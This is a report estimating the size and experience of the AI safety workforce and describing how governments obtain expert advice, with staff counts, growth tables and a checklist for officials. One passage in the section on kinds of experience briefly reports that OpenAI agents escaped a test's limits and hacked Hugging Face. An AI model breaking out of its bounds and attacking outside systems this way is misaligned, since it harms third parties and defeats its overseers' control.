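# How many experienced AI safety experts there are, and how they advise governments

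## Who counts as an AI safety expert, and how governments take advice

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The harm might come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to break into computer networks, or from people losing control of the systems. The field is made up of technical AI safety and AI governance. Technical AI safety researchers test models, study how they work inside and train them to behave as intended. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that control how people build and use AI. From a government's point of view, the expert pool is everyone who works mainly in either area and could advise on it.

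The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its researchers recently compared the hacking ability of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

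How to respond to that gap is a governance question. If the gap lasts, a government that sees a dangerous skill appear in a closed model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar. It could use that time to repair its own networks or to try to agree limits on release with the developers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) mentions work of the second kind, on publication norms that would keep potentially dangerous models from spreading. Designing such a norm requires some knowledge of models and a lot of knowledge about law, companies and other governments.

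Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. A neighbouring community, AI ethics, grew out of the study of harms that deployed systems had already caused, and many of its members do not call their work AI safety. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) treated the two as one community when they surveyed 93 researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*: 32 technical, 26 from fields such as psychology and social science, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and ethics. They recruited mainly through one conference, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that computer scientists dominate the field and treat safety as a technical problem, although other industries took decades to build up their safety management. An official who advertises for an "AI safety expert" will therefore probably hear from people who can test a model, but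 may not hear from people who know how to run a safety regime.

### How the field grew

People have speculated about machines that outsmart humans since the mid-twentieth century, but organised work on the problem is recent. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to the dangers such a system would pose, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Most of the early work was theoretical. According to Burden and colleagues, researchers modelled an AI as an agent that maximises some goal and asked what could go wrong if people specified the goal badly.

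Very few people were involved. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, spent some months of 2009 with the group in California's South Bay and remembers about twenty people there, with many more commenting on blogs. That figure is an estimate from memory, and her post, *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, argues for the claim in its title. Her dates support that claim, since the group was active before DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

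Two developments enlarged the field. Starting in 2012, deep learning, the training of large layered neural networks, produced results that made advanced AI look less remote. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about risk to a wide audience. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, opened in August 2016, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar. Technology companies set up safety teams, and more of the work became experimental.

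Even then the field was small and loosely organised. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes it as "still a nascent research community" with no independent conference, and in 2023 Burden and colleagues still wrote of "only hundreds of people" working on the most extreme risks. By 2026 the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI had a conference, where Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents.

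State institutes came last, starting with the UK's AISI in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the early ones as technical government bodies focused on safety, whose core activity is testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. That may be slightly high, because UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members of the institutes' international network, including the UK itself and the EU. The American member, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, gives it a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for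 Super Intelligence.

Given this chronology, hardly anyone can have worked in the field for more than about 26 years. Anyone with more than twelve years of experience must have joined before the Puerto Rico conference, when the field was still a small group of people.

### Three kinds of experience

CVs and job advertisements tend not to distinguish between years in the field, total professional experience, and knowledge of how government works. Years in the field means the time since a person began working mainly on AI safety, while total professional experience is the length of the whole career. Knowledge of how government works means knowing which department holds which power, how a bill moves through the legislature, what a regulator can enforce, and who has to agree before the government can act.

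Suppose a minister has to decide whether developers must report it when an AI system breaks out of a safety test. The question is a live one. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the UK's AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Three advisers are available to the minister, all of them invented:

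| Adviser | Years in the field | Total professional experience | Knowledge of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning professor, new to safety | Under 1 | 25 years | Slight |
| Safety researcher, three years out of university | 3 | 3 years | Slight |
| Civil servant | 0 | 20 years | 20 years' worth |

The professor understands how developers train such agents and can tell whether a company's explanation of the failure is plausible. But she may not know of earlier tests in which models did something similar, or which safeguards other researchers have already tried and found inadequate. The safety researcher knows that literature, has perhaps built such a test, and can say what an incident report would need to contain for others to learn from it. But he has never seen a rule fail in practice, and could easily draft a requirement that no department has the power to enforce. The civil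 servant would notice that problem at once. She also knows whether an existing law already covers the case, who would receive the reports and how long new legislation would take, but she cannot tell when a company's reply leaves out the important part.

If the minister's office asks for someone with twenty years' experience, it will get the professor or the civil servant, each of whom has spent less than a year in AI safety. Asking for experience in AI safety will get it someone in his first job. None of the three is a bad adviser, but relying on any one of them alone would be risky.

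Surveys can also blur the distinction between experience in AI safety and experience in AI more broadly. Bo and colleagues report that their 93 respondents had a mean of 4.44 years' experience in AI safety and ethics, with 31 having two years or less and 6 having ten or more. But their questionnaire asked for years of research "on AI or AI-related topics", so the hypothetical professor could truthfully have ticked ten or more. The survey is evidence that the community is young, but some of the respondents who reported the most experience may be new to safety after long careers in related fields.

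A person can be a leading expert in machine learning without having a worked-out view on its dangers. David Krueger gives a first-hand account of this in *Diary of a Doomer*. He joined the University of Montreal in 2013, when it was among the best places in the world to study deep learning, partly to find out whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction. He found that they mostly had not thought about it. He recalls Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, blaming public concern on too much science fiction. This is one campaigner's memory of one laboratory more than a decade ago, and far more AI researchers have considered the question since.

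Bengio's later career shows that years in the field can also be given too much weight. Krueger now calls him an ardent advocate for addressing the risks, and Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers. Someone who arrives late with deep knowledge of the technology can overtake people who have been in the field for longer. Years in the field are a useful measure of how much a person has had the chance to learn, but a poor guide to their judgement.

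### The forms that advice takes

Governments get advice on AI safety in at least seven ways. Some advisers are permanent staff. Others are secondees, whom an employer such as a university lends to the government for a time, or fellows, whom a paid, fixed-term programme places in a policy office. Ministers appoint expert panels and departments hire consultants. Anyone may send written evidence to an inquiry or consultation, and ministers and officials hold informal briefings with whomever they choose to see. The usual arrangements are as follows, though countries and offices differ:

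| Form | Who chooses the adviser | Who pays | Whether the advice is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | The department, through official recruitment | The department | Rarely, unless a minister releases it |
| Secondees | The host department, with the home employer's consent | Usually the home employer | Rarely |
| Placed fellows | The programme selects candidates; the host office accepts one | Often the programme's funders, sometimes the host | Rarely |
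| Appointed expert panels | A minister or agency head | The government, though members may get only expenses | Usually, at least the final report |
| Outside consultants | The department, by contract | The department | At the department's discretion |
| Written evidence | Advisers put themselves forward, sometimes by invitation | The adviser or the adviser's employer | Usually for parliamentary inquiries, less reliably for departmental consultations |
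| Informal briefings | The minister or official who grants the meeting | The adviser's employer | Almost never |

Money from outside government supports secondees, many fellows, most witnesses and nearly everyone who gives an informal briefing. This arrangement appeals to departments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector, but an office that can't attract such people may only be able to get experts on loan. The drawback is that somebody else has chosen, or at least paid for, the person giving the advice.

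Publishing expert advice lets other specialists find mistakes in it. Appointed panels are the best at this, and their reports can influence regulation. *Activism by the AI Community* notes that expert work for the European Commission produced published ethics guidelines for AI, and that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that forthcoming EU regulation would build on that work.

In late November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, received advice on AI both in private calls and in a published letter. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do, but it does not give their answers. The two directors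 of the AI Security Institute (AISI) put their advice in writing, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the government published on the Monday at Burnham's request. Civil servants' advice to a prime minister normally stays private. Because this letter was published, outside researchers could read and dispute the institute's case, which they could not do with what the two company heads said.

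Although the letter was published, it still relied on the companies for some of its evidence. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised it, the directors drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups, and many of the statistics came from the developers' internal assessments. One was Anthropic's figure that its Claude models did the main part of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AISI cannot demand better data because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Government employees may therefore still be passing on facts that only a company could check.

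### What to ask before relying on the advice

A minister or official can judge an adviser without judging the science. They should first get answers to the following questions, preferably in writing.

1. What exactly is the decision, and which kind of experience does it call for? Whether a test result is sound and whether a regulator could act on it are separate questions, and they may need separate people.

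2. When did the adviser start working mainly on AI safety, and on what? A start date and a list of projects are more use than a total of years.

3. Where do the facts come from? The adviser should be able to say which ones they checked, which ones a developer supplied and which ones nobody outside the company could verify.

4. Who pays the adviser, who did before, and who may next? In the September letter Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who was taking what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. She considered this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether some conflicts are too serious for an adviser to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

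5. How sure is the adviser, and what would change their mind? AISI's directors were open about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their central judgement, that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight, with its qualifier: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They also named things that might slow progress, among them shortages of computing power and of new training data. Advice that arrives without any such list deserves a second conversation.

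6. Has anyone outside the adviser's own circle looked at it? *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit community that leans heavily on trust and reputation and has a large influence on policy for its size. Two advisers who agree may have learned the argument from the same person.

7. Will the advice be published, and if not, who else in government will have the knowledge and the time to challenge it?

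## Counting the people who work on AI safety

AI safety has no licensing body or professional register, so any count of the people who work in it is an estimate. Some people have listed the organisations in the field and guessed the staff of each. Others have searched for safety staff at the large AI companies, counted research papers, or included everyone whose work touches the subject. The results range from about 400 people to several thousand. Much of that range comes from differences in date and definition, so an official who quotes one of these figures should also give its date and definition.

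### Listing organisations

The fullest public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work. Two people who each work half time make one FTE. The non-technical group includes people in governance research, forecasting and advocacy, and some government staff. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

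For the 2025 figures, he first listed every organisation he could find, using web searches, an AI research tool and data from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. He then checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the names on its published work, and settled on a number he calls "an intuitive guess". For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, he worked from research agendas and papers, and counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Many policy groups cover more than AI safety, so he also guessed what fraction of their staff to include. His totals include only organisations that were still active.

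He published the list row by row, so an official can see where the people work. More than half of the 66 active technical entries have five people or fewer, while six entries account for about a third of the people. Those six are AISI (50), Anthropic (40), the testing group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29).

Government bodies account for about one in eight of the FTEs on McAleese's list. AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office, which applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, have 135 between them across the technical and non-technical tables. The share is higher in evaluations, the testing of models for dangerous abilities, where AISI has 50 of the 100 FTEs and METR and Apollo Research have the rest. McAleese gave each organisation a single category, so this count leaves out organisations that test models but are listed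 under another heading. Even so, a government that wanted outsiders to check its own institute's tests would have few organisations to choose from.

### Errors in the list

Some figures in McAleese's post don't match. He gives 629 technical FTEs, which is the sum of the rows in his table, but the table's printed total is 645, apparently left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice. He also gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, while his table has 45 and 489. Without three organisations that have closed, the technical rows add up to 604 FTEs. Adding the 489 non-technical FTEs makes 1,093, close to the 1,100 in his summary, so the errors matter little.

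McAleese's guesses for single organisations matter more, and readers have challenged several of them. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while McAleese had guessed 10. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence considered his figure of 25 for that centre too high, because perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the risks of advanced AI. He also lists the China AI Safety and Development Association with 10, although it is a network of existing institutions and has no staff of its own. His technical guesses therefore seem too low, and some of his policy guesses too high.

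McAleese's count leaves some people out altogether. It includes governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but lists none for Anthropic, and one reader pointed out that it missed many Chinese research groups. The biggest gap is probably in universities. The count excludes researchers who split their time between making models perform better and making them behave as intended, as well as full-time safety researchers whose groups aren't called safety groups. McAleese accepted the criticism. He had used the number of people at AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the size of the field.

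One reader estimated the undercount from how McAleese's figures had changed. His 2022 figures showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 figures showed more than 100 for the same year. He seemed to keep finding people who had already been working for years. The reader reasoned that if the present count has the same flaw, the true number is probably 50 to 100% higher, which would be 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600.

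McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but said he had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he gave each one its present size from the day it opened, so his count includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This change raises the figures for early years even if he found nobody new. Another reader, who was around in 2015, would have guessed at most 30 people for that year, while the new method gives about 50. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than the missing academics and the low guesses for large technical teams.

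### How fast the number is growing

An increase from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 is growth of about 40% a year. But the models McAleese fitted to his data give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

The main reason for the mismatch is that the two totals come from different lists. Some of the extra people in 2025 were working at organisations that already existed in 2022 and that McAleese had not yet found, or had not counted. His 2025 list allows a fairer comparison. Adding up only the organisations founded by the end of 2022, at their 2025 sizes, gives 680 FTEs for that year instead of 400:

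| | Technical | Non-technical | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as McAleese counted it then | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2022, rebuilt from the 2025 list | 386 | 294 | 680 |
| 2025, active rows | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |
| Yearly growth from the original 2022 count | 26% | 70% | 40% |
| Yearly growth within the 2025 list | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| McAleese's fitted rate, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | About 30% | Not given |

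The 40% is probably too high, because it includes people McAleese had missed as well as new recruits. The 17% is probably too low, because it leaves out growth inside organisations. The rebuilt figures count 25 people in every year for an institute that grew from 5 to 25 after 2022. Actual growth since 2022 was most likely between the two estimates. They differ most for non-technical work, where nearly two-thirds of the 294 people were missing from the first count.

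McAleese's fitted growth rates cover the whole period since 2010. For technical staff he used an exponential curve, and slow growth before 2020 lowers its rate. For non-technical staff he found that a straight line fitted well. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so it has no fixed percentage rate, and he does not explain how he got one. He may have calculated it from the growth from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025, which works out at 30% a year. If so, the figure is weakly supported, because the 10 FTEs for 2010 are Google DeepMind's 2025 governance headcount applied to the year the company opened.

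McAleese's earlier projections were too low, as the undercount would suggest. In March 2024 a forum user called Vaipan asked what had happened to a 2020 figure of only 400 people in the field. McAleese answered with his own 2022 estimate, also about 400, and a model that had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year. Applying that rate to all 400 people for a year and a half gives about 580. He suspected that the true number was much higher, because he thought universities had grown faster than the new organisations. The model also predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth fewer than he later counted.

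In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and by 2025 there were more than 300. These counts don't depend on his guesses about staff. Some of the researchers may have relabelled work they were already doing, since the tag is easy to add. But even an official who distrusts the staff figures can treat the increase as a sign that the supply of governance researchers has grown.

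### Counting safety staff at the companies

In her Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) argued that the leading AI companies put very few of their people into safety. The companies had refused to give her figures, so, according to the full text in Mint (*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

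Glass.ai used a wide definition that included people who keep systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also looked at staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But a public search misses anyone who has no profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety.

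OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that it spreads safety work across its key teams, and that counting 119 of the 373 people as its own "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risk. This is plausible, because an engineer who builds a safeguard into a product may not appear on a safety team's page. But Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and nobody outside the company can check its claim while it keeps its staff figures private.

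The comparison with McAleese is rough, because the two counts are six months apart and use different definitions. He counted 40 people at Anthropic, about a third of Glass.ai's figure. He counted 105 FTEs across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including 20 in governance, and had no entry for xAI. Replacing his 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 1,093 to about 1,360.

### Reconciling the figures for OpenAI

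McAleese listed OpenAI at 15 technical FTEs, fewer than Apollo Research. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on Olson's column, mentions "roughly 200" safety staff at the company. Both figures could be about right, because the count can vary widely with the definition used.

McAleese's count of 15 covers people who do technical safety research full time, as far as he could tell from the research itself. The number may have been larger a year earlier. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that 14 of about 30 safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, which would leave about 16. Mint reports that the company had dissolved its best-known safety team, Superalignment, within a year of announcing it in 2023. When a company breaks up a named team, outsiders have more trouble finding the people who stay.

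Adding the 10 people McAleese lists under governance brings OpenAI's total to 25, about 175 short of 200. Under a definition like Glass.ai's, the rest could plausibly be people who look for misuse, secure the company's systems, test products before release or work on how a chatbot should respond to a distressed user. Few of them would publish research, so few would turn up in a search of papers.

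Glass.ai's total is consistent with such a number. Of the 373 people it counted, 119 were at Anthropic, which leaves 254 at the other three companies. If 200 of those were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, according to Mentat's figures, Google DeepMind would have about 50. That fits with the reader who thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40.

But this only shows that the figures are compatible. Olson gives no separate number for OpenAI, and Mentat gives no source for its 200. Mentat also says that Olson does not disclose her counting method, although her column describes it. An official should treat 15 as a fair guess at one kind of expert and 200 as an unconfirmed claim about a wider group. The narrower group is probably the relevant one at OpenAI for a question about whether a training method can make a model honest, but a question about how the company detects criminals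 among its users would need people from the wider group.

### Counting papers

Research papers leave a public record, so counting them involves less guesswork than counting staff. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers that ten large conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and argue that it does not. To answer this, they first had to decide which papers were about safety.

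The researchers used a language model to classify each paper, by its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning, and told it to keep doubtful cases. A second model from the same family then read the papers the first had kept and scored how central safety was to each. The researchers dropped those where safety was a minor topic, which left 2,182 safety papers over the six years.

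| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, but their share of all conference papers rose only about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. The number of safety papers roughly doubled each year, far faster than any estimate of growth in the number of people working on AI safety.

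Part of this difference comes from the definition. Silva and Oduro count attacks on large language models, and defences against them, as safety, but they class the same kind of work on narrow image-recognition systems as reliability. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore counts as having moved into safety, though she may not think she has changed field. Many others probably made similar switches as language models came to dominate machine learning. Their papers are safety research by this definition, but they don't show that more people have made safety their main job.

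The sorting seems fairly reliable. Silva and Oduro ran a sample through another company's model, and it gave the same answer as the study's model 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. The two models agreed less often, on 85% of papers, about whether safety was central enough for a paper to stay in. Cohen's kappa for that decision, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. One of the researchers checked 34 of the disagreements and agreed with the study's model in 29. The yearly totals could be off by a good deal, but they are very unlikely to be off by enough to erase a 38-fold rise.

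Estimating the number of people from the number of papers is harder. If each of the 1,282 papers in 2025 had five authors, and each author appeared on three of them, there would be about 2,100 authors. If only a quarter of those worked mainly on safety, the number would fall to about 530. All three assumptions are invented, and changing any of them would change the estimate a lot.

This count includes very few governance experts. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal with technical governance and policy, while interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) together make up 72% of them. Silva and Oduro also left out journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports, where much policy work appears, so their figures are of very little use for estimating how many people could help a government write a law. The figures are good evidence that safety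 has become a normal topic in machine learning, and they suggest that a government could find far more people with some technical knowledge of it than in 2020.

### Broad estimates and the count of 2026

The highest figure in circulation comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a website that summarises research on the field, 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI, including researchers at the large companies and in universities. This is a second-hand report of a round number, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other evidence. The same website cites it as a sign that counts like McAleese's miss many people who work on safety part-time or inside larger organisations.

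Part-time workers are the main reason the broad and narrow figures can both be right. If twenty researchers in a university department each spend a tenth of their time on safety, a broad count includes twenty people, a count in full-time equivalents includes two, and a count of people who work mainly on safety includes none. All twenty may be useful to a government that wants a single technical question answered, but the department may have nobody who knows the field's past results and disputes well enough to serve as a standing adviser.

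A newer count may settle some of this. In spring 2026 a contractor working for MATS spent several weeks trying to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending, and MATS was expected to publish the results later that year. The contractor's notes describe problems that will affect any such list. One person can hold senior posts at several organisations, so a careless count would include them more than once. Some organisations devote only part of their effort to AI. The contractor estimated that share at 10 to 25% for one training scheme for young researchers. Independent contractors may not appear on any organisation's team page.

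### How large the pool probably is

The table compares the counts. The last column gives the likely error in treating each figure as the number of people working mainly on AI safety at that date.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, first count | 2022 | FTEs at AI safety organisations | About 400 | Too low |
| McAleese, second count | September 2025 | The same, from a longer list | About 1,100 | Probably too low, though some policy entries are too high |
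| Olson, with Glass.ai | March 2026 | Staff in safety-related work at four companies | 373 | Uncertain; the definition is wide but the search misses people |
| Silva and Oduro | November 2026, on papers from 2020 to 2025 | Safety papers at ten conferences | 34 in 2020, 1,282 in 2025 | Not a count of people; misses most governance work |
| 80,000 Hours, as *Safety Research & Resources* reports it | Undated | People working on major AI risks, including at companies and universities | Several thousand | Probably too high, if it includes part-time work |

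Adding one year's growth at 17% to the 1,093 FTEs on McAleese's list gives a low estimate of about 1,300 for late 2026. This relies on all his guesses, including the 15 people at OpenAI. A high estimate is about 3,000, based on the assumptions that his list covered only half the field, the worst case his reader suggested for technical staff, and that the field then grew by 40%.

The evidence therefore supports a range of roughly 1,300 to 3,000 FTEs. Until a better count appears, a figure near 2,000 is reasonable for planning, because the corrections for company staff and academics both raise the low estimate, and the reader's worst case rests partly on a change in McAleese's method.

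A government could newly recruit or consult only some of the people on the 2025 list. Of its 1,093 FTEs, 135 already worked for the three government bodies, and another 79 belonged to groups that McAleese classed as advocacy.

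## Estimating how many have long experience

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety specialists by years in the field. An official who wants one has to estimate it from the field's size, its growth rate and how many people leave, then check the estimate against surveys and the founding dates of organisations. Five years is a convenient starting threshold for long experience, although people disagree about whether it is right.

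### A formula for the share with long experience

A field that grows quickly consists mostly of newcomers. Suppose 100 people work in it today. Over the next year it grows by 21%, and 10 of the original 100 leave. It then has 121 people, of whom 90 were there before and 31 are new, so 90 out of 121, or 74%, have at least one year's experience. If growth and losses stay the same for another year, the share with at least two years is 74% of 74%, or 55%. For yearly growth g, a yearly loss a and any number of years k:

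share with at least k years = ((1 − a) / (1 + g))^k

This assumes that everyone arrives with no experience in the field, that nobody comes back after leaving, and that veterans are as likely to leave as newcomers.

The other inputs come from McAleese's 2025 count of 604 technical FTEs, growing at 21% a year, and about 500 in governance and other non-technical work, growing at about 30%. If nobody ever left, 39% of the technical people and 27% of the governance people would have five years or more of experience. The table shows how departures change these numbers.

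| Yearly loss | Technical, 5+ years | Governance, 5+ years | Both, 5+ years | Technical, 10+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 135 | 368 | 90 |
| 5% | 180 | 104 | 284 | 54 |
| 10% | 137 | 80 | 217 | 31 |
| 20% | 76 | 44 | 120 | 10 |

Even in the top row, two-thirds of the field has less than five years' experience. The loss rate also matters a great deal because it compounds. At 10% a year, about 41% of any group leaves within five years.

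### How many people leave

The 10% is an assumption, and there is little evidence for it. AI Watch, a volunteer website last updated in June 2024, records about 9,000 positions at organisations connected with AI safety, some with start and end dates. According to those dates, people held about 3,100 positions at the start of 2020, and 308 positions ended that year, or about 10%. The same calculation gives 18% for 2018 and 7% for 2022. The rate may have fallen only because the volunteers had not yet recorded the later departures.

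These percentages could be wrong in either direction. More than 6,000 of the positions have no end date, and the site does not distinguish current jobs from those whose end nobody recorded. It also covers whole AI companies, including 363 people listed for OpenAI, most of whom probably never worked on safety. People who leave a position often stay in the field. AI Watch links Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to ten organisations, so his job changes would look like several departures from the field even though he stayed in it.

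Closures point to a lower rate. Three technical organisations on McAleese's list, which together had 25 of its 629 FTEs (4%), shut in 2024. Some of their staff will have found other safety jobs, and other people will have left organisations that stayed open. A loss rate between 5% and 15% seems plausible, but 10% is not a measured figure.

### Checking the formula against 2015 and 2020

Anyone with ten years' experience in 2025 was already working in the field in 2015. If no one had left, the formula gives 90 such people on the technical side, which implies a technical field of 90 people in 2015. McAleese's data gave about 50 for that year, which he agreed was too high. Daniel, the commenter who guessed at most 30, was counting people who did research on existential risk from AI.

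With 10% losses the formula gives 31, but this isn't comparable to Daniel's 30, which is the number of people in 2015, before a decade of departures. If 10% of them left each year, about ten would remain.

The formula goes wrong here because it assumes steady growth. McAleese's graphs show slow growth until about 2020 and fast growth afterwards, and such a field has fewer people with long experience than a steadily growing one of the same size. If there were 30 people in 2015, the technical side must have grown by an average of 35% a year to reach 604. At that rate, with no losses, only 135 would have five years' experience instead of 233. One person's recollection is weak evidence, and he may have had a narrower kind of work in mind than McAleese did. Still, both his figure and McAleese's are well below 90.

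Founding dates allow a similar check for 2020. The date when an organisation opened doesn't reveal how long its present staff have worked in the field, since a veteran may have moved to a new company and a graduate may have joined an old one. But the dates do help to show how large the field was in 2020, and apart from people who left and came back, the number with five years' experience in 2025 can't be larger than that. Applying McAleese's two methods for estimating past staff to his 2025 list gives:

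| Size of the field in 2020 | Technical | Governance and other | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, steady growth | 233 | 135 | 368 |
| Organisations founded by 2020, at their latest size | 154 | 227 | 381 |
| The same organisations, each growing from one person | About 80 | About 90 | About 170 |

The formula's total is close to the second row's, but it includes too many technical people and probably too few in governance, where several of the larger groups, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, were already open by 2018. The second row is too high because most organisations have grown. The third may be too low for organisations that expanded quickly and then stopped, a weakness McAleese acknowledged. If 10% of people leave each year, the second row implies that about 225 people have five years' experience, and the third about 100.

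### If the field is larger than the list

Doubling the size of the field doubles every figure, as long as the uncounted people resemble the ones McAleese counted. The formula would then give 434 people with five years' experience after 10% losses, or 735 with no losses.

The missing people may well differ from the others. The number of veterans would more than double if the missing people are mostly university researchers who have worked on safety for years, but it would rise by much less if they work at new organisations. A reader of the EA Forum version of McAleese's post thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. To estimate how many people have long experience, it would be more useful to know when those organisations opened than how many there are.

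### What surveys of researchers report

Surveys collect people's own reports of how long they have worked in the field, but the results depend heavily on who answers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of technical safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. AE Studio ran the survey no later than 2024, since some respondents worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed that year.

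The formula predicts that 55% to 68% of people in the technical field would have at least two years' experience, depending on how many leave. In AE Studio's survey, the share was 40%. If that were right and the same pattern held for longer periods, only about 10% would have at least five years, or some 60 of the 604 technical people. But AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on two internet forums, and respondents came from training programmes such as AI Safety Camp and MATS as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. Senior staff with little time for forums were probably less likely to take part.

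The survey by Bo and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it was sent mainly to conference attendees who had published a paper or held a senior position, which excludes many beginners. Of its 93 respondents, 43 (46%) reported at least five years of experience, and 85% reported at least two. Six reported ten years or more. If that share held across McAleese's 1,100 people, about 70 would have that much experience, more than twice as many people as Daniel remembers working on existential risk in 2015. Some of the difference must come from the survey question, which counted all research on AI.

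AI safety is young partly because AI research is young. In the sample for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 68% of 541 AI researchers were 35 or under. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated from company staff numbers and paper counts that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, between 19% and 27% of people in the field would have more than five years' experience, even if nobody left. So officials looking for people with long experience may not find a much higher proportion of them among AI developers than among safety specialists, although there are far more developers.

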